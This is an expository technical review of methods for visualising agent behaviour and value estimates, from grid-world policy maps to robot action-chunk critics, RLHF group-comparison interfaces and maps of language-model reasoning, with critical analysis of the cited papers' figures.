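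In the main setting, 34 goals away from the edge had four neighbours that all led to them, yet the agent reached each of these goals from fewer than three-quarters of the starting cells. More distant cells led to traps instead. Across all five settings, in 54% of the maps, at least half the cells led to a single trap, and more cells led to that trap than to the goal. At least three-quarters of the cells led to the goal in only 17% of the maps.

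The low support may partly come from the way the agents learn. Under the printed training rule, the network updates its estimate for each cell the agent leaves. The run ends at the goal, so the network never directly learns a value for the goal cell. But an agent next to the goal compares that value with the values of its other options. If the code follows the printed rule, the choice of the last step depends on an estimate generalized from nearby cells.

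The arrows on these maps also show the true value of every cell, which estimated values cannot. With Dash's discount factor of 0.99, an agent that reaches the goal in ten steps has a true state value of 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.91, and an agent heading for a trap has a true value of exactly 0. Dash's maps do not include the network's estimates, but colouring the cells by them would show where the network predicts a reward that the agent will never receive.

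The method needs a complete list of states and an environment with no randomness. On Racetrack's slippery road, most actions have two possible next states, and an arrow would also have to show the change in velocity. Dash suggests that continuous states and camera images would require approximate graphs. Dash did not test whether other people can read the maps.

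## Maps of robot and language-model behaviour when states cannot be listed

Dash could draw an arrow for every cell because a grid has a short list of cells. A robot that sees through a camera almost never receives the same image twice, and a language model can continue a text in more ways than anyone could list. For these systems designers can draw only a sample of behaviour, and they have to decide what a single mark stands for. Four displays from 2025 and 2026 made quite different choices:

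| Display | One mark is | Position depends on | Colour shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of a robot's options | A motion the robot could make next | The motion's numbers, reduced by PCA | Estimated Q-value |
| Map of a robot's states | A state from a recorded run | The state's representation, reduced by PCA | Predicted reward for one step |
| Chart of robot behaviours | A short recording of a simulated robot | Similarity to other recordings | Which comparisons the user has made |
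| Map of reasoning | A question plus the reasoning so far | How likely the model finds each answer, reduced by t-SNE | Whether the final answer was right |

Only the map of a robot's options uses colour for expected reward, and each such map covers a single moment.

### Rating a robot's possible next motions

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images, a written instruction and readings from the robot's joints into a chunk of actions for the next few dozen time steps. In *VGAS*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted a small model of this kind to new simulated tasks with only five demonstrations per task. The adapted model usually reached for the right object but often narrowly missed it, so they had it propose eight chunks at a time and trained a critic to estimate each chunk's Q-value. The robot carries out the start of the chunk with the highest estimate.

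In most of the tasks, a chunk has 32 steps of seven numbers each, or 224 numbers, which PCA reduces to two. White dots on the map mark the model's proposed chunks, and a red dot marks the demonstrator's. The background colour shows the estimated Q-value, from dark blue for low to yellow for high. All the chunks on one map are options in the same state, so the map works like a Q-Glyph for long, continuous motions. Maps looked alike only when they came from neighbouring moments, so an overview of a whole run would take many of them.

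Xu and colleagues compared the VGAS critic with one trained by conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard method that lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the demonstrations so that the robot does not choose them because of overestimates. On the CQL critic's map, all the proposals lie in a uniformly dark area, whereas on the VGAS critic's map the colours darken gradually with distance from the demonstrator's chunk. They conclude that the CQL critic cannot distinguish a near miss from a failure.

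The gradual darkening is no surprise, because the training imposes it. For each chunk that differs from the demonstration, the VGAS critic learns the target

target = y − β · (weighted squared distance from the demonstrated chunk)

where y is the training target for the demonstrated chunk and β is 2 or 5, depending on the task. Errors in the position of the robot's hand count five times as much as errors in its orientation or grip. With y = 1 and β = 5, chunks at squared distances of 0.02 and 0.10 have targets of 0.9 and 0.5. The map confirms that the critic learned this pattern, but not that closer chunks succeed more often. Xu and colleagues themselves call closeness an imperfect proxy for success.

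The success rates are a better test. The maps come from the ten tasks in the last column.

| Method | Success, all 40 tasks | Success, mapped tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 39.8% | 45.8% |
| CQL critic, same network | 41.8% | 50.1% |
| VGAS critic | 49.0% | 59.0% |

The critic with the graded map did best, as expected from the maps. But the CQL critic also did better than no critic, which would be unlikely if it were choosing at random among the proposals. The robot takes the chunk with the highest estimate, however small the margin, so estimates shown in the same dark blue can still rank the chunks usefully, even though the colour scale was too coarse to show the differences.

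Much of the benefit also comes from staying close to the demonstrations. Success fell to 36.4% without the distance-based training, but only to 45.5% without the separate training on future reward. Yellow on these maps therefore indicates similarity to the demonstration at least as much as high expected reward.

### A reward map without the successes

In *SLOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped states instead of options. Their agents plan with a network that predicts the next states and rewards, where the reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The researchers used PCA to project states recorded during runs, then drew the predicted reward as a coloured surface above them. Two earlier methods, TD-MPC2 and MoDem, produced flat or nearly flat surfaces, while SLOPE produced one with clear slopes.

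A flat surface is not an error here. Li and colleagues left successful states off the map because their very high predictions would have distorted the surface. All the remaining states have a true reward of 0, so a surface that is flat at 0 is exactly right. It is just no help to an agent that plans only a few steps ahead and can't yet reach the goal. SLOPE therefore trains the network to predict a different quantity, the shaped reward:

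shaped reward = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ(s) is the highest estimated Q-value in state s, so a move earns a bonus if it leads to a state with a sufficiently higher estimate.

The surface therefore shows a one-step change in estimated value, not the value itself. In the corridor with the pit, with exact values for Φ, going right from s2 has a shaped reward of 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0. The shaped reward for going right is also 0 in the other three cells, although their values range from 7.29 to 10. Going left gives −1.54 in s2 and −17.29 in s1. An agent with exact estimates that always chose the best action would therefore also produce a flat map. Slopes come from inferior actions or inexact estimates. SLOPE's estimates are inexact by design, since its training penalises underestimates more than overestimates.

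The slopes seem to help the agent learn. On five simulated tasks, SLOPE's average success rate was 92%, compared with 55% for MoDem and 0% for TD-MPC2. A real robot trained with SLOPE pushed a cube to its target in 13 of 20 trials, compared with 3 of 20 for MoDem. But readers can't check whether the surface rises towards success, because the map leaves out the successes. Showing the successes in a separate colour would solve this without stretching the scale, as it would for the impossible Q-values on Racetrack.

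### Comparing groups of robot behaviours

It is hard to write down a reward for some behaviours, such as a backflip. Engineers can instead use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people watch two clips at a time and choose the better one. A network learns from these choices to predict rewards, and the agent trains on those predictions. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that lets people compare whole groups of clips.

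An earlier tool, CLRVis, showed behaviours on a t-SNE map. Kompatscher and colleagues tried t-SNE and PCA but rejected both, partly because users would have to find and circle the clusters themselves. They chose hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar behaviours into larger groups. In ten test cases, true rewards within its groups varied less than within clusters found on t-SNE or PCA maps.

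The interface shows the groups as concentric rings. Each segment of the innermost ring is one behaviour, recorded as a series of joint angles and positions, and segments further out are larger groups. When the user clicks on two segments, their clips play side by side, and the user chooses the better group. If the groups have five and eight members, the program turns this choice into eight pairwise preferences. In the researchers' trials, using all 40 possible pairs often led to policies that stopped improving too early. Grey lines across the middle suggest comparisons on which three reward-predicting networks disagree, and coloured lines show comparisons the user has already made.

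The chart hides the predicted rewards so that they do not influence the user. This is sensible for collecting people's own preferences, but it means nobody can use the chart to check what the networks have learned.

Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tested the interface by teaching Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to move to the right. Each person used both the new interface and a standard one that shows pairs, for seven rounds of three minutes, and the networks retrained after each round. The order of the two interfaces varied. With the new interface, people gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time, with a slightly lower error rate (10.8% against 12.8%). They found it more efficient but harder to use.

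The trained policies earned an average reward of 1,043 with the new interface and 648 with the standard one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The new interface produced the better policy in seven of the ten cases. If the two were equally good, the new one would still do better in at least seven cases about 17% of the time. The effect of the chart itself is also hard to judge, because participants followed the program's suggestions for about two-thirds of their comparisons, as instructed.

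The paper's abstract gives a more impressive figure, a 69.34% increase in the final policy's return. This comes from a simulation on six tasks in which a program replaced the user. The program picked its comparisons by looking up the true rewards, which a real user can only judge by eye.

The 69.34% figure is probably not a percentage increase either. The researchers rescaled the rewards so that the middle half of the results spanned one unit. They report that comparing suggested groups was 41.3% better than comparing pairs, and that choosing one's own groups was another 28.04% better. These add up to exactly 69.34%, which suggests they are differences on the rescaled scale, since successive percentage increases would compound. When every simulated user gave the same number of preferences, the advantage over pairs was smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.078).

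Even with this chart, Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 behaviours per round, and they doubt that the design would suit language models.

### From answer probabilities to a map of reasoning

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*, mapped language models as they reasoned through multiple-choice questions. A state is the question plus the sentences of reasoning written so far. To turn this text into numbers, the program asks how likely the model would be to give each answer at that point. The distance from state s to answer c is

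d(s,c) = p(c|s)^(−1/|c|)

where p(c|s) is the probability of the answer and |c| is its length in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. The exponent keeps long answers from looking unlikely merely because they are long. The program then divides the distances by their sum. If three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, their distances are 2, 4 and 10, and the state's coordinates are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625.

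The correct answer always comes first in the list, so that states from different questions can share a map. t-SNE then reduces the lists to two dimensions. States from runs that ended in the correct answer are blue and the others are red, and darker shades show where there are more states. Separate maps show successive fifths of the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues typically used 50 questions with ten runs each. The method needs the model's answer probabilities, so it does not work with models whose developers keep these private.

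On the maps, wrong runs often settled near an answer after 20–40% of the reasoning, while correct runs settled in the last fifth. The researchers checked this without the projection by measuring how the distance to the final answer changed. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the distance shrank by about 2.5% per step in wrong runs and grew by about 2.6% in correct ones. They also report that the model's preferred answer midway matched its final answer more often in correct runs. That is hard to reconcile with the first finding, because if a run settles early on a wrong answer, the model's preferred answer should match its final one from then on.

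Their measure of how directly a run crosses the map is less reliable, because they calculated it from t-SNE positions, which can distort distances. They found that models and methods with more direct runs were more accurate.

### Predicting which answers are right

Zhou and colleagues used the coordinates, together with the agreement between midway and final answers, to train a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote. It predicts whether a run's answer is correct. When the model answers a question several times, runs with better predictions count for more in the final vote. With ten runs per question, the gains over an unweighted vote were small:

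| Question set | Unweighted vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 62.3% | 63.0% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 37.0% | 43.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.0% | 54.0% |

With up to 50 runs on StrategyQA, the weighted vote reached more than 65% accuracy, while the unweighted vote levelled off at about 30%. Guessing on these yes/no questions would score 50%, and choosing the opposite of the unweighted vote would score about 70%. The predictor may have learned that the model's usual answer to these questions was wrong, without recognising good reasoning.

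The order of the coordinates may also be a problem. The researchers tested the predictor on the data behind the maps, which lists the correct answer's coordinate first. If the predictor received the coordinates in that order, the order would have revealed which answer was right. Shuffling the answers before the test would rule this out.

### Adding expected reward to the reasoning map

Blue and red show how one run ended, and a state's position reflects how likely the model would be to answer correctly if it stopped reasoning immediately, which is roughly the Q-value of the action "answer now". Neither shows the state value, which here is the model's chance of going on to finish correctly. A state from which the model succeeds 60% of the time, for example, is blue or red by chance.

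The difference matters in one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a question about the price of an appliance. When the model worked out the correct answer, 28%, the coordinate for that answer was only 0.077. Two sentences later, the model chose 36%, and the coordinate had risen to 0.182, close to the 0.2 that would mean no preference among the five options. The model would probably have earned the reward if it had answered immediately, but it continued and chose the wrong option.

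Colouring the map by value would require running repeated continuations from each state, as Li, Yan and colleagues did on mathematics problems. The largest model that Zhou and colleagues tested wrote about 13.6 sentences per run, so 500 runs contain about 6,800 states. With 128 continuations from each state, a single map would take about 870,000 continuations. It would take less computation to do this for a few hundred states and train a network to estimate the rest, but those estimates would need checking too.
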